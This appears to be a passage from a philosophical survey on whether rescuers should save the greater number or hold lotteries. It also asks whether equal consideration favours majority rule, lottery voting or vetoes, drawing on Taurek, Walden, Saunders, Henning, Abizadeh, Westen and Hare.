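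Vong thinks the existing weighted lotteries are inadequate for such cases and proposes a new one. It is meant to reflect both comparative fairness, which concerns how we treat people's claims relative to one another, and absolute fairness, which concerns how many claims we satisfy. *Constrained Fairness in Distribution* identifies formal problems in Vong's rule and recommends keeping the two concerns separate, so that the balance between them can vary with the kind of good. Vong also thinks that when people compete repeatedly, fairness depends on more than the present draw. Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, contrasts this view with that of Broome, who considers each draw at a single time.

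### Has chance already decided?

Walden thinks a rescuer can save the many and still give people equal chances, because chance has already divided them into groups. In Walden's example, Ranger Rick can reach only one of two islands, with three people on one and two on the other. While he is in his office, he knows nothing except these numbers. As far as he can tell, any given castaway has a 3/5 chance of being on the larger island. If he plans to save the larger group, each castaway therefore has a 3/5 chance of surviving. If he holds a people lottery, the chance is

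(3/5 × 3/5) + (2/5 × 2/5) = 13/25,

and if he tosses a coin it is 1/2. All three methods give the five castaways equal chances, so Walden considers them all fair. The good of saving more people then only has to break a tie between fair methods, and doesn't have to outweigh fairness.

Rick can look through his binoculars and identify someone on the smaller island who has no chance if he saves the many. Walden replies that Rick has learned nothing of moral importance, just as he would learn nothing of moral importance by discovering that one castaway is wearing a blue hat.

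Each of Walden's figures is the average number of survivors divided by five. So from the office, asking which method gives everyone the best equal chance is the same as asking which method saves the most people. Taurek could object that Rick has to justify his decision to the person he can now see, and that Rick's earlier ignorance did not improve that person's prospects.

Lang and Lawlor reply to Walden that drawing lots shows equal concern for people, which only a moral agent can do, and not the currents that carried the castaways to their islands. Henning also denies that an earlier chance event is enough to make a decision fair. In Henning's example, a racist captain lets someone die because of their skin colour. A colleague whose presence would have prevented this had stayed at home because of a coin toss a few days before. The toss gave the victim an even chance of rescue, but it doesn't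 make the captain's choice impartial.

Walden can answer that there is no such prejudice in the standard rescue case. Some may think that only a coin offers a real chance, but he has a good reply, which is that if the laws of physics fix where castaways drift, they also fix how coins land. Saunders gives a harder case for Walden, in which a fisherman always goes to sea alone and four other people only ever sail together. If both boats get into trouble, the fisherman was never going to be in the larger group, and everyone could have known this beforehand.

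Bradley argues differently for saving the many. In the example, the Joker will randomly divide three hostages, Alice, Bob and Carol, into a pair and a single person. At noon, before the division, Batman must fill in a form choosing which group will live. Choosing the pair gives each hostage a 2/3 chance of surviving, compared with 5/9 from spinning Timmermann's wheel and 1/2 from tossing a coin, so they all want him to choose the pair. Carol ends up alone. At one o'clock, the Joker loses the form and asks for another. Bradley thinks it would be absurd for Batman to toss a coin now, because he has learned nothing relevant since noon. Batman doesn't mistreat Carol by choosing the pair again, though she was unlucky to end up alone.

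Bradley concludes that rescuers should save the larger group in general, but the case better supports a narrower conclusion. At noon, Carol had every reason to want Batman to stick to one policy even if the Joker lost the form. Saunders's fisherman never had a similar reason to want rescuers to save the many. Bradley denies that the history matters and gives the example of castaways whose canoes have drifted to two islands. It is hard to believe that the rescuer should save the larger group if the currents were truly random but not if they were deterministic. This is a strong objection to relying on physical chance, but someone who cares about what people had reason to accept beforehand can give the same answer for both kinds of current and still think the fisherman's case is different.

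### Letting fairness and numbers both weigh

Mixed views give some weight to people's chances and some to the number of survivors. Lang and Lawlor argue that considering only the number leaves something out, even when the same number would survive whatever we do. In 1842, an American court convicted a sailor named Holmes after the crew of an overloaded lifeboat threw passengers overboard. The crew had spared themselves, the women and children, and men whose wives were on board. The court held that they should have drawn lots. As Lang and Lawlor point out, a rule that looks only at numbers would permit a crew to sacrifice only the Irish passengers, as long as no more people died than necessary. Henning could reply that the wrong lies in the prejudice, not the lack of a lottery. But passengers could hardly trust a crew to choose impartially when the crew's own lives were at stake.

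In Lang and Lawlor's main example, a government can destroy only one of two meteorites. One is heading for an island of 100,000,002 people and the other for an island of 100,000,001. They think it would be absurd to let one extra person decide which island is saved, and favour a coin toss. If the second meteorite were heading instead for a single man, Tom, they would save the island without a coin toss. They explain that in the first case we weigh one extra life against a chance of survival for more than 100 million people, while in the second we weigh about 100 million extra lives against a chance for Tom.

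A simple model shows where this reasoning can lead. Suppose that leaving someone with no chance is as bad as losing a fraction c of a life, and that these harms add up. If the groups contain a and b people, with a the larger number, a coin toss costs (a − b)/2 lives on average and avoids a harm of cb. Tossing is therefore better when

a/b < 1 + 2c.

With c at 0.1, we should save two people rather than one, toss a coin between the two islands, and save an island rather than Tom. But we should also toss a coin between 1,100,000 people and 1,000,000, which few people would accept, since on average 50,000 more people would die than if we saved the larger group. With a much smaller c, we would toss a coin only when the numbers were nearly equal. Lang and Lawlor don't commit to any formula, and they could let the harm grow more slowly than the number of people. They admit that their view leaves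 some cases uncertain, but they prefer an uncertain answer to a definite one that is wrong.

Tossing a coin between the islands gives half a chance to everyone on the smaller island but takes half a chance from everyone on the larger one, so the total amount of chance falls. A mixed view must therefore base the toss's value on the equality of the chances, or on the fact that nobody is left without one. Henning's argument against treating chances as goods makes it harder to explain why either should matter so much. Bradley also points out that, on Lawlor's earlier version of the view, if there were 2,000,001 hostages, Batman should choose the larger group at noon but toss a coin at one o'clock.

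Lawlor extends the mixed view to rescues that may fail. Suppose a rescuer has time to try to save only one person, with a 10% chance of success for Smith and 20% for Jones. If the rescuer tosses a coin, Smith has a 5% chance of surviving and Jones has 10%. A draw weighted two to one in Smith's favour would give each about a 6.7% chance. But the rescuer would then save someone only about 13% of the time, compared with 20% if they always tried for Jones. Lawlor thinks both chances and results matter here too, so a coin toss is more attractive when the success rates are 19.9% and 20% than when they are 0.01% and 99.99%.

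A people lottery also gives both considerations some weight, and Saunders recommends weighted lotteries partly for this reason. Lawlor objects that such a lottery could require us to save one person and let a million die. The average loss is still less than one life, because the lone person would win only about once in a million draws. So the objection has to be about what the rescuer should do when that happens. To give the lone person a chance at all, the rescuer must be willing to let a million people die if that person wins the draw.

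## Does an equal say require majority rule?

A lottery that might leave a million people to die is hard to accept. A lottery to decide how a town spends its money is less alarming, and might be fairer than a majority vote if the same residents lose every time. Saunders uses lottery voting, in which one randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome, to test the common belief that democracy, political equality and majority rule belong together.

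### Three ideas that come apart

On Saunders's definitions, a group is democratic if its decisions respond appropriately to its members' expressed wishes. It has political equality if every member has equal influence, or an equal chance of influence. It follows majority rule if the option with the most votes wins.

A group can have democracy, political equality or majority rule without the others. If a decision affects women more than men, the group might give each woman two votes and each man one. This would be democratic, because everyone would have some influence, but not politically equal. Tossing a coin between the options treats everyone equally but is not democratic, because it ignores what people want. Lottery voting, in which one randomly drawn vote decides the outcome, is both democratic and equal, but it is not majority rule, because the less popular option can win.

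The argument depends on counting an equal *chance* of influence as political equality. Someone could object that equality requires equal influence over the actual result, which lottery voting doesn't give, because the one ballot drawn decides it. But Saunders aims to show only that majority rule needs a justification of its own, not that lottery voting is usually better.

### Ten grants and two blocs

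Suppose a town of 100 people receives a grant every year for ten years. Each year, the same 60 residents want to spend it on sport and the other 40 want to spend it on the arts.

| Rule | Grants for sport | Grants for the arts | Unspent grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lottery voting, on average | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Coin toss, on average | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| No spending unless everyone agrees | 0 | 0 | 10 |

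The veto in the last row protects the status quo, so nothing passes unless the two sides reach a bargain. Saunders discusses a similar conflict between people who care about efficiency and a smaller group who care about beauty. He thinks it unfair for the larger group to win every time, but also unfair for a quarter of the population to win half the time, as they would on average with a coin toss. Fairness seems to call for proportional results, and proportional chances may be the best substitute when those aren't possible.

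Lottery voting, which draws one ballot at random to decide the outcome, satisfies fewer people on average than majority rule. If 60 of 100 residents prefer one option every year and the other 40 prefer another, majority rule satisfies 60 people each year, while lottery voting satisfies an average of (0.6 × 60) + (0.4 × 40), or 52. Saunders accepts this kind of reduction because under majority rule the same people lose every time.

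Drawing ballots can also produce results far from the average. The grants divide six to four only about a quarter of the time. The arts supporters win more than half of them about 17% of the time, and lose all ten about 0.6% of the time. Taking turns would guarantee a six-to-four split, but Saunders considers this impractical when groups change, and expects each side to manipulate the agenda so that important decisions come up on its turn. Neither problem arises in this town, where the blocs are fixed and the grants are alike, so taking turns seems better than drawing ballots.

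Majority rule does better than lottery voting when coalitions shift. Suppose that five people are each equally likely to favour either of two options, whatever the others think. Each gets their way about 69% of the time under majority rule and 60% of the time under lottery voting. Saunders agrees that majority rule may well be preferable in such a group. Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, argues that frequent referendums can produce these shifting coalitions, because people belong to many groups at once and nobody will be in the minority on every question. That would help a linguistic minority whose members disagree about taxes and transport, but not the town's arts supporters, who vote together every time.

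### Voting power and success

The arts supporters seem to have a complaint, but they each have as many votes as everyone else. One way to check whether votes are equal is to measure voting power without considering what people actually want. On the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, a standard one, a person's voting power is the chance that changing their vote would change the result if everyone else voted independently and was equally likely to choose either side. In a group of five under majority rule, one person's vote can change the result only when the other four split evenly. This happens in 6 of 16 cases, so each person has a power of 3/8.

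Voters have equal power, measured before their preferences are known, if each has the same chance of casting the deciding vote. They have equal success if each gets their way equally often, given how people actually vote. If three members of a five-person group that decides by majority always vote together against the other two, all five have equal power, but the three always get their way and the other two never do.

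In *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, the political theorist Arash Abizadeh objects that the standard measure leaves out some of the power that the three have, because it counts only the power to change the outcome alone. If two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, each helps to cause the death, even though either shot alone would have been fatal. Similarly, each of the 60 sport supporters helps to cause the town's decision. Abizadeh proposes a measure that gives partial credit for such contributions, and takes it to show that members of permanent minorities have less power than others with equal votes. On this view, people can gain power from others who vote the same way without controlling them. Abizadeh's *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) concludes that political equality sometimes requires unequal procedures, such as federalism.

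If Abizadeh is right, majority rule fails to give the town's residents an equal say. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, test the claim by imagining 2,000,001 white voters who always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 Black voters who always vote against it. They agree that the Black voters have an objection, but doubt that it concerns their power as individuals. They measure a person's power by asking what would happen if that person voted each way while everyone else voted as before. A white voter who supports the measure is one of 2,000,001 on the winning side, and a Black voter who switched to supporting it would be one of 2,000,002. Either would be on the losing side if they voted against it. Even if each voter on the winning side gets partial credit for the result, the two have almost the same power.

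Abizadeh could reply that a white voter would oppose the measure only if something had changed white voters' minds generally, and that voter would then still be on the winning side. Ingham and Kolodny object that this reasoning supposes a different past. Their example is Jones, who prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it. If Jones had not prayed, the forecast would have been dry and it probably wouldn't have rained, but Jones has no power over the weather.

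They also show that someone who usually loses can have more power than someone who usually wins. Suppose voter 1 always disagrees with voters 4 and 5, while voters 2 and 3 side with voter 1 in 20% of decisions and oppose voter 1 in the rest. Voter 1 loses 80% of the time but is decisive in every win, while voter 5 wins 80% of the time but is never decisive. On Abizadeh's scale, a winning vote scores 1 in a majority of three, 3/4 in a majority of four and 3/5 if all five agree. The table gives average scores when voter 1 favours a proposal.

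| | Voting for the proposal | Voting against it |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Voter 5 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Abizadeh's position also has an awkward implication. If being constantly outnumbered reduces a person's power, then political eccentrics such as libertarians and Bolsheviks may deserve extra votes. Abizadeh avoids this by defining persistent minorities by social position, such as race or language, instead of opinion. Ingham and Kolodny answer that the same reasoning also makes a Bolshevik less powerful if he votes however the party instructs.

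In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025), Abizadeh defends the broader idea that people can have power without being decisive, or even without acting. For example, a mafia godfather gets his way because his henchmen anticipate his wishes. But the henchmen would act differently if his wishes changed. If one sport supporter came to prefer the arts, the other 59 would still vote for sport, so the godfather example doesn't show that this person has power over the result.

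Ingham and Kolodny suggest other explanations of the minority's complaint: its members never get what they want, the policies themselves may oppress them, and the majority has more power *as a group* than the minority does. Neither policy in the town oppresses anyone, so the complaint there is best understood as being about never getting what they want or about the power of groups. Majority rule can therefore give each person an equal vote and still be unfair.

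### What lottery voting gives up

Lottery voting gives minorities some chance of success, so extremists could win too. Saunders replies that a racist policy is wrong because it is unjust, whether or not most people want it, so courts should be able to block it under both majority rule and lottery voting. He also considers limiting the draw to options with at least 10% of the vote, but admits that this may reduce equality. His answer about courts is more convincing. *When Should the Majority Rule?* similarly distinguishes institutions that protect individual rights, such as the US Bill of Rights, from those that protect a minority's interests, such as the Senate filibuster. Lottery voting gives minorities a chance to advance their interests, but it can't secure anyone's rights.

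Another objection to lottery voting is that the side with the better argument might lose. If debate moves opinion from 50–50 to 75–25, the smaller side can still win the draw. Saunders points out that persuasion can also fail to change the result under majority rule. If debate moves opinion from 90–10 to 60–40, the minority has persuaded many people and still loses. Under lottery voting, every convert improves a side's chances, so both sides always have a reason to seek more support.

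Different ballots might also produce conflicting policies, but so can different majorities. One majority may want lower taxes, another more spending on schools and a third more spending on defence, when the country can afford only two of the three. Saunders would put closely connected questions to a single vote. He would also protect each decision for a period, so that the losers couldn't demand another draw the next day.

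Saunders's case for lottery voting is harder to make for questions that have a correct answer. Suppose each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right. A majority vote among five people will be right 68% of the time, and one among 101 people about 98% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century. A randomly drawn ballot will be right only 60% of the time, however many people vote. Saunders doubts that political decisions often meet the theorem's conditions, and recommends lottery voting mainly for conflicts of interest. This seems right, but it makes the case for lottery voting depend on what people are disagreeing about.

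Lottery voting also gives people little reason to compromise, because a group need not settle for half of what it wants if a lucky draw might give it everything. Saunders hopes that public voting and a sense of responsibility would restrain unreasonable demands, but that is a rather weak reply for a society already divided into hostile blocs.

### Honest ballots and consensus

Lottery voting does encourage honesty, whereas plurality voting can reward insincerity. Suppose the three friends each vote for one destination, the one with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles any tie. Bob votes for one beach and Cait for another. Al likes the Alps best and Bob's beach second. If he votes for the Alps, each destination has a one-third chance, but if he votes for Bob's beach, it wins. Al will therefore vote insincerely if he prefers the certainty of his second choice to an equal chance of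 all three.

If the friends agree to draw a ballot instead, Al's vote matters only if his ballot comes up, and it then decides everything. He can only lose by naming anything but his favourite. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that rules of this kind are the only ones that meet certain conditions. His theorem concerns a single choice among at least three options. Voters may rank the options in any order without ties, and the rule turns these rankings into a probability for each option. Gibbard's conditions are:

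- Nobody can ever raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit.
- The rule never selects an option that everyone ranks below some other option.

Any rule that meets both conditions gives each voter a fixed chance of being the person whose first choice wins. Anonymity makes these chances equal, which leaves only lottery voting. Without the second condition, we could pick two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but the group might miss an option that everyone preferred to both.

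Honest voting has some connection to equality, because a rule that rewards insincerity favours people who can predict how others will vote. But Gibbard requires that nobody *ever* gain by lying, which is much more than voters need to be equal. With two options, majority rule gives nobody a reason to lie either, so the theorem doesn't favour a lottery in the standard rescue case.

The drawback of this honesty is that lottery voting ignores everything below a person's first choice. Suppose the town could spend a grant on a park with both a pitch and a stage. Everyone rates their own side's project at 100, the other side's at 0 and the park at 70. Lottery voting then has an expected value of 60 for each sport supporter and 40 for each arts supporter. Everyone would do better with the park, but nobody votes for it. Majority rule doesn't select it either, because the 60 sport supporters can outvote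 the others to get their favourite.

In 2012, Jobst Heitzig and Forest Simmons proposed a way to combine proportional chances with consensus. Each voter names a consensus option and a favourite. If everyone names the same consensus option, it wins. Otherwise, the favourite on a randomly drawn ballot wins. If all the others name the park, a resident who refuses gives up a guaranteed 70 for an expected 60 or 40, so nobody has a reason to refuse. The method is consistent with Gibbard's theorem because the best consensus option to name depends on what other people name.

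The method lets each person veto the consensus, but a veto leads to a lottery instead of protecting the status quo. One stubborn or careless voter can therefore deprive everyone of the park. Heitzig and Simmons have since worked on methods that allow partial consensus, in which people can support a compromise on the condition that enough others do too.

### A vote among the people in danger

Muñoz compared rescues to elections in order to ask which moral principles treat people as equals. Henning (2023), in *Numbers without aggregation*, goes further and argues that people in danger have a right to a say in the rescue. The argument has four premises:

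1. The rescuer should respect the equal claims of the people in danger to have a say.
2. This means giving each of them as much influence as impartiality permits.
3. Majority rule is the way to do this.
4. If everyone votes for their own rescue, majority rule will select the larger group.

The rescuer must therefore save Bob and Cait if all three people vote for themselves. If they vote for a coin toss instead, the rescuer should toss a coin, even if the rescuer thinks this is a mistake. Henning compares this to surgery, where a doctor should respect a patient's refusal even when the operation would be best for the patient.

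This approach challenges Taurek's claim that the owner of a life-saving resource may choose whom to save. Taurek began with an owner who needs the resource to stay alive. Henning points out that this person has two grounds for deciding, ownership and having their own life at stake. A rescuer who is safe on shore has only ownership, which Henning thinks gives a weaker claim to decide than having one's life at stake.

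Henning also hopes to avoid adding claims together. Al can't survive if the rescuer goes to Bob and Cait, so their claims to rescue conflict, but the rescuer can meet all three claims to a say by giving each person an equal vote. If the rescuer refuses to hear the result and saves Bob and Cait, Henning thinks all three have the same complaint as they would if the rescuer had ignored the vote and saved Al. So two votes matter because counting them is how the rescuer shares the power to decide, not because they make it right in themselves to save two people.

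Often there is no time for a vote, so Henning asks rescuers to estimate what people would decide, as we might for a friend whose house is on fire. If we know that she would save her stamps, we should save them even if she would be better off with her diary. Without special information, the rescuer should assume that people want to live. This gives the usual answer, but it gives Al rather little say, because the rescuer assumes that he would vote for himself and lose, and never asks him.

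Someone could also doubt that equality gives Al a claim to a say at all. Cox (2022), in *Democracy and Social Equality*, denies that people need equal political power to relate to one another as equals. In an example from Kolodny that Cox discusses, ascetic warriors run a society, give everyone their due and take no advantage for themselves. Kolodny thinks the warriors still rank above everyone else, but Cox questions this. A rescuer who considers each claim fairly but consults nobody is in a similar position to the warriors. Henning's appeal to autonomy may still give Al a claim to a say, but that is different from a claim to have his interests considered equally.

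When people face unequal harms, Henning suggests giving them votes in proportion to what they have at stake, and no vote if their stakes are far too small. Someone who might lose a finger then has no vote against someone who might die. But enough people who might lose a leg could outvote the person who might die, and enough people who might lose a finger could outvote those who might lose a leg. These pairwise results form a circle, which Henning accepts because each vote has a different electorate, and we don't expect different electorates to agree. This explains the circle well, but it oddly implies that people who might lose a finger gain a vote if the rescuer can also help people who might lose a leg, even though the danger to their fingers is the same.

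### Why not draw one of their votes?

Lottery voting would also give Al, Bob and Cait an equal say, so Henning needs a reason to prefer majority rule. One reason is that once we have drawn a ballot, the other voters could have voted differently without changing the result. Their votes affected only the odds. Henning doubts that odds matter in themselves, but this doubt is about the value of chances, not about equality.

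Henning then supposes that odds do matter, and argues that people should be able to vote for them as well as for outcomes. Suppose eight people vote for a 90% chance of X and a 10% chance of Y. A ninth person wants the chances to be 80% and 20% and, knowing how the others have voted, votes for a 100% chance of Y. If we draw one ballot at random and follow it, the overall chance of X is 8/9 × 0.9 = 80%. The ninth person gets the odds they wanted against everyone else's wishes, which Henning considers dictatorial.

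But the ninth person succeeds only because the other eight don't respond. If they all switched to voting for X with certainty, its chance would rise to 8/9, or about 89%. Any of the nine could have used the same tactic, so the rule favours nobody. Gibbard's theorem doesn't exclude the tactic, because it assumes that voters maximise expected utility, and such a voter who prefers X will want its chance to be as high as possible. The ninth person cares about the odds for some other reason, perhaps fairness.

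Henning could avoid the problem by letting people vote only for outcomes, but considers this restriction arbitrary. Yet Henning's own rule restricts ballots too. Once people can vote for any set of odds, they have more than two options, so May's theorem no longer applies. Henning relies instead on an extension by Robert Goodin and Christian List, in which each person names only one option and the option with the most votes wins. As Henning shows, this rule can select the option that most people like least. Suppose five people rank X first, four rank Y first and four rank Z first, and everyone who prefers Y or Z ranks X last. X wins with five votes, although eight of the 13 people rank it last.

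The remaining premise is that each person should have *as much* influence as impartiality permits. Before anyone knows how the three people in danger will vote, each has a 1/2 chance of being decisive under majority rule and a 1/3 chance under lottery voting. Majority rule therefore gives everyone more influence, but both rules distribute it equally. If influence is valuable, it is reasonable to prefer the rule that gives everyone more of it, and the reason for doing so is autonomy.

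The comparison changes once the votes are known. If Bob and Cait outvote Al, either of them could change the result under majority rule by switching sides, but Al could not. Under lottery voting, each of the three could shift the chances by one third. Ingham and Kolodny doubt that equality requires equal power at this stage, since swing voters have more of it than loyal party supporters and few people regard this as undemocratic. If they are right, Al can't complain that majority rule gives him an unequal say, but Bob and Cait can't make that complaint about lottery voting either.

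## Is equal consideration definite enough to choose between these readings?

If neither majority rule nor lottery voting gives anyone an unequal say, equality can't be the reason to choose one over the other. Muñoz thinks the same is true of Parfit's and Taurek's principles. On this view, equality requires only Anonymity, which excludes dictators and privileged classes but allows votes, vetoes and lottery tickets.

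Anonymity alone is slightly too weak, because a rescuer who always steers left satisfies it without thinking about anyone. We could also require that a person's claim sometimes help that person and never harm them. This would exclude always steering left. It would also exclude always saving the smaller group, since Cait's claim would then count against her when she joined Bob. The vote, veto and lottery readings would all still meet both requirements.

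Muñoz ends with a bolder conjecture, inspired by a reply to Parfit that appeared after Taurek's death, that there is "no convincing argument from neutral premises" for or against counting the numbers. The question may be so fundamental that nothing deeper could answer it. Muñoz isn't defending Taurek's view, which the paper calls "extreme, bordering on incredible". The conjecture also goes beyond the point about Anonymity, because even if equality can't decide between the readings, some other consideration could. Muñoz allows that a few existing arguments might do this.

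*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially, reaches a similar view from infinite cases, though it is mainly about bracketing, or setting aside the people for whom we can't tell which option is better. Suppose we can save either an endless list of people, a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, or another endless list, b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. Impartiality suggests that these rescues are equally good. Adding one more person, b₀, improves the second rescue, so it should now be better than the first. But we can also pair a₁ with b₀, a₂ with b₁ and so on, which suggests that the first rescue and the enlarged second one are equally good.

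One solution is to call rescues of different endless lists incomparable, and another is to give up transitivity. The essay asks why Taurek's followers can't make the same moves about Al, Bob and Cait. It describes the three readings as an equal additive vote, an equal power to block a duty and an equal influence on the odds, and concludes that "the notion of equal consideration may be quite indeterminate".

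The contradiction never arises in a finite rescue, because we can't match Al one to one with both Bob and Cait. The infinite case shows that an impartial theory can do without exact equality between different people's survival, but it gives us no reason to give it up when numbers are finite.

### Is equality an empty idea?

The legal scholar Peter Westen (1982), in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, made the more sweeping argument that the principle of treating like cases alike has lasted for thousands of years because it has no content. On his view, we need other values to decide which cases are alike before we can apply it. Burton, in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, quotes Westen's claim that statements of equality collapse into "simpler statements of rights". Westen thought the extra step of talking about equality caused confusion, and wanted to banish the idea as an explanation in law and morals.

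History gives Westen some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025), the dominant view of equality from Plato and Aristotle until Rousseau was that like cases should be treated alike. This principle was little use to critics of slavery, because anyone who believed slaves were inferior by nature could deny that slaves and masters were like cases.

Westen's analysis also fits the rescue case fairly well. If Al, Bob and Cait have equal claims, each has a claim of the same kind. But we still have to know whether that claim is something to add to the others' claims, a power to block a duty, or a right to a lottery ticket. Once we know that, we can state each person's claim separately and leave out the word "equal".

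One reply is that equal consideration can have content even if it isn't enough to choose between these readings. It requires more than treating like cases alike, because it also rules out treating *whose* interest something is as a relevant difference. A rescuer who prefers Al because of his race therefore can't defend the choice by saying that Bob is a different kind of person. In *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, Westen (1983) answered two critics, Chemerinsky and D'Amato, who believed that equality had content of its own. He maintained that the emptiness was part of the word's meaning, using "all men are created equal" as an example.

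Westen could restate the ban on favouritism as a right, but this doesn't seem to remove the comparison between people. Suppose a donor offers scholarships and turns down every applicant from one ethnic group. None of them had a right to the money. If the donor wronged them, it was by treating them worse than others for a bad reason. We can call this a violation of their right against discrimination, but we can't explain that right without mentioning how the donor treated the other applicants.

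### Treating people as equals

Dworkin's contrast between equal treatment and treatment as an equal seems to give equality more content when people's stakes differ. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagined having two children with the same disease, which was killing one and making the other uncomfortable, and only one dose of a drug left. Tossing a coin would give them equal treatment but would not show equal concern. To treat people as equals, we have to respond to what each has at stake, which explains why Al's life comes before Bob's headache. But when Al, Bob and Cait all stand to lose their lives, their stakes are the same, and the contrast doesn't settle how to combine them.

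According to the encyclopedia, most political theorists accept that people are moral equals but disagree about what treating them as equals involves. Zanetti (2021), in *Equality*, thinks the possibility of disagreement is part of the idea itself, not just a result of unclear thinking. Anyone who wants a richer conception of equal consideration must therefore defend it without relying on the decision rule it is supposed to support.

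Equal consideration could naturally be read as equal influence. The table compares unanimity rule with majority rule and lottery voting, on the initial assumption that each of the three friends is equally likely to favour either option.

| Rule | Each person's chance of changing the verdict, before preferences are known | Who can change the verdict once Bob and Cait oppose Al |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 1/2 | Bob or Cait |
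| Unanimity rule | 1/2 | Al |
| Lottery voting | 1/3 | Each can shift the odds by 1/3 |

Under unanimity rule, if Al joined the other two, the tie would become a win for them, but if Bob changed sides, it would still be a tie. Before preferences are known, every rule gives the three friends equal influence. Once they are known, only lottery voting does. So requiring equal influence either rules out none of them or leaves only the lottery. An argument for majority rule therefore needs a further premise, such as Responsiveness. Muñoz points out that Henning, who argues for majority rule on the ground that people have a claim to a say, calls Responsiveness plausible without trying to derive it from impartiality.

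Requiring that a choice be justifiable to each person raises a similar problem. A rescuer who takes the boat to Bob and Cait instead of Al can tell Al that two people needed it there and only one needed it here. Parfit would think this a good justification and Taurek would not. Even if we agree that Al is owed a justification, we still need to know whether it can include the numbers.

In a letter to Nagel in 1976, Rawls suggested a way to get from treatment as equals to a particular form of equal treatment. We represent people as equal moral persons who must agree on principles, and whatever form of equal treatment they agree on is the right one. "What more is needed?" he asked. Nagel answers that we need to know why agreement under Rawls's conditions determines what is right. Rawls requires a unanimous choice and, unlike Harsanyi, doesn't let the people choosing assume they have an equal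 chance of being each person. These conditions ensure that urgency counts rather than numbers, which is what the two sides dispute.

Nagel defends comparing people in pairs, but he also says that this method and combining everyone's viewpoints into one both "count everyone fully and equally". So even a philosopher who defends acceptability to each person doesn't claim that equality alone leads to it.

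### Accepting more than one reading

Nagel doesn't think we have to choose one reading. He needs to show only that his egalitarian reading of moral equality is acceptable, and he can allow that the utilitarian and rights-based readings are acceptable too. A theory based only on rights would leave out too much, since overall outcomes must matter to some extent, while utilitarians leave out limits on what we may do to people. What we ought to do depends on how these values combine, and Nagel gives no formula for combining them.

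A pluralist may not need a formula for weighing considerations in the standard rescue. A right not to be killed permits the rescuer to save either Al or the other two, and Al's need is as urgent as Bob's or Cait's. Neither consideration counts against saving the two, so if total benefit has even a little weight, the rescuer should save them. Taurek can reject this conclusion only by giving total benefit no weight.

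This result depends on which values are on the list. If equal chances also matter for their own sake, they count in favour of a coin toss, and the rescuer has to know how much they matter compared with an extra life. Two rescuers might weigh the two values differently, and so act differently, without either treating Al as less important than Bob.

### Does the kind of decision matter?

A pluralist could try to avoid weighing values by using each reading for a different kind of decision. Suppose Al is healthy, and Bob and Cait will each die without one of his kidneys. If they voted, Bob and Cait could outvote Al and take both kidneys. Almost everyone thinks Al should have a veto, because the decision is about what others may do to his body. If the three share a house and disagree about the heating, a veto would only protect the present temperature, so a vote seems better. If they jointly win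 one theatre ticket, they will probably draw lots for it.

The purpose of the decision seems to select a reading in these cases, but for reasons that have little to do with equality. A society in which everyone had an equal vote on how each person's kidneys were used would satisfy Anonymity, but it would be terrible to live in. We let people control their own bodies because they can be badly harmed when others take that control, and equality adds only that everyone should have the same control.

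Nagel explains that Rawls meant the priority of the worst off as a principle for judging economic institutions and did not use it to allocate particular goods directly. Someone could therefore favour the worst off when designing a tax system and still count lives in an emergency.

The approach is less helpful when people disagree about what kind of decision they face. Taurek treats the boat as something its owner may use to help whomever they like. Henning treats the rescue as a decision that belongs to the people in danger, and defenders of lotteries treat it as the allocation of a good that can't be divided. Anyone who accepts one of these descriptions has already largely accepted the rule that goes with it.

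### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Some arguments for saving the many don't start from equality. In one, Al, Bob and Cait are behind a "veil of ignorance", in the position of Harsanyi's observer. None of them knows who would be alone, so each would want the rescuer to save the larger group.

Muñoz reports Kamm's reply that veil-of-ignorance arguments for saving the greater number prove too much. Suppose a surgeon can save five patients by killing a sixth person for their organs. If you have an equal chance of being any of the six, your chance of surviving is 5/6 if the surgeon may kill and 1/6 if not, so you would permit the killing. Yet many people who would save five rather than one believe that we may not kill someone as a means of saving others. They can't rely on the veil in one case and ignore it in the other.

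A sceptic about numbers can also refuse the premise that a choice made in imaginary ignorance binds people who know where they are.

### Improving one person's chances at a time

Sometimes rescuers don't know who is where. Barnett (2021) uses such cases against Taurek in the guest post *Save the Five*. A later paper, also called *Save the Five*, develops the argument from one modest premise, that we should improve someone's chance of survival if we can do so without affecting anyone else. The paper draws on Hare (2016), *Should we wish well to all?*, which defends doing what is best in expectation for everybody, arguing that many separate dealings with individuals can add up to dealing with a group.

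Six people have numbers from 1 to 6. Someone rolled a die yesterday and sent the person whose number came up to a small island, and the other five to a big one. Nobody knows the result. Suppose we can decide each person's treatment separately, using one of two buttons:

- Button s saves the person if their number came up, which gives them a 1/6 chance.
- Button b saves the person if their number did not come up, which gives them a 5/6 chance.

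Pressing s for everyone saves exactly one person, as sending the ship to the small island would. Pressing b for everyone saves exactly five, as sending it to the big island would. In any of the 64 possible combinations, changing an s to a b improves the chance of the person it was pressed for and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The premise therefore rules out every combination except six b's, so we should save the five.

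A sceptic could reject the premise to allow a chance that nobody dies. If we press s for person 1 and b for the others, all six survive when the die shows 1, but two people die on any other roll. The paper describes this as unappealing because it sharply reduces person 1's chance of survival just to link that person's fate with the others'.

A more promising response is to accept the verdict about the 64 combinations but deny that it carries over to a choice with only two options. The paper objects that this needs independent motivation. Hare's work suggests one. According to a review of his book *The Limits of Kindness*, he considers the view that we may defer to what we would prefer if we knew all the facts. Whatever the die showed, a fully informed follower of Taurek would have no preference between the two islands, so they may have none now. But when they choose between s and b for person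 1, their informed preference would depend on the result, so they can't defer to it. They would have to go by the chances and choose b. Hare prefers to go by people's prospects in both kinds of case, but he calls the question "a difficult, open problem".

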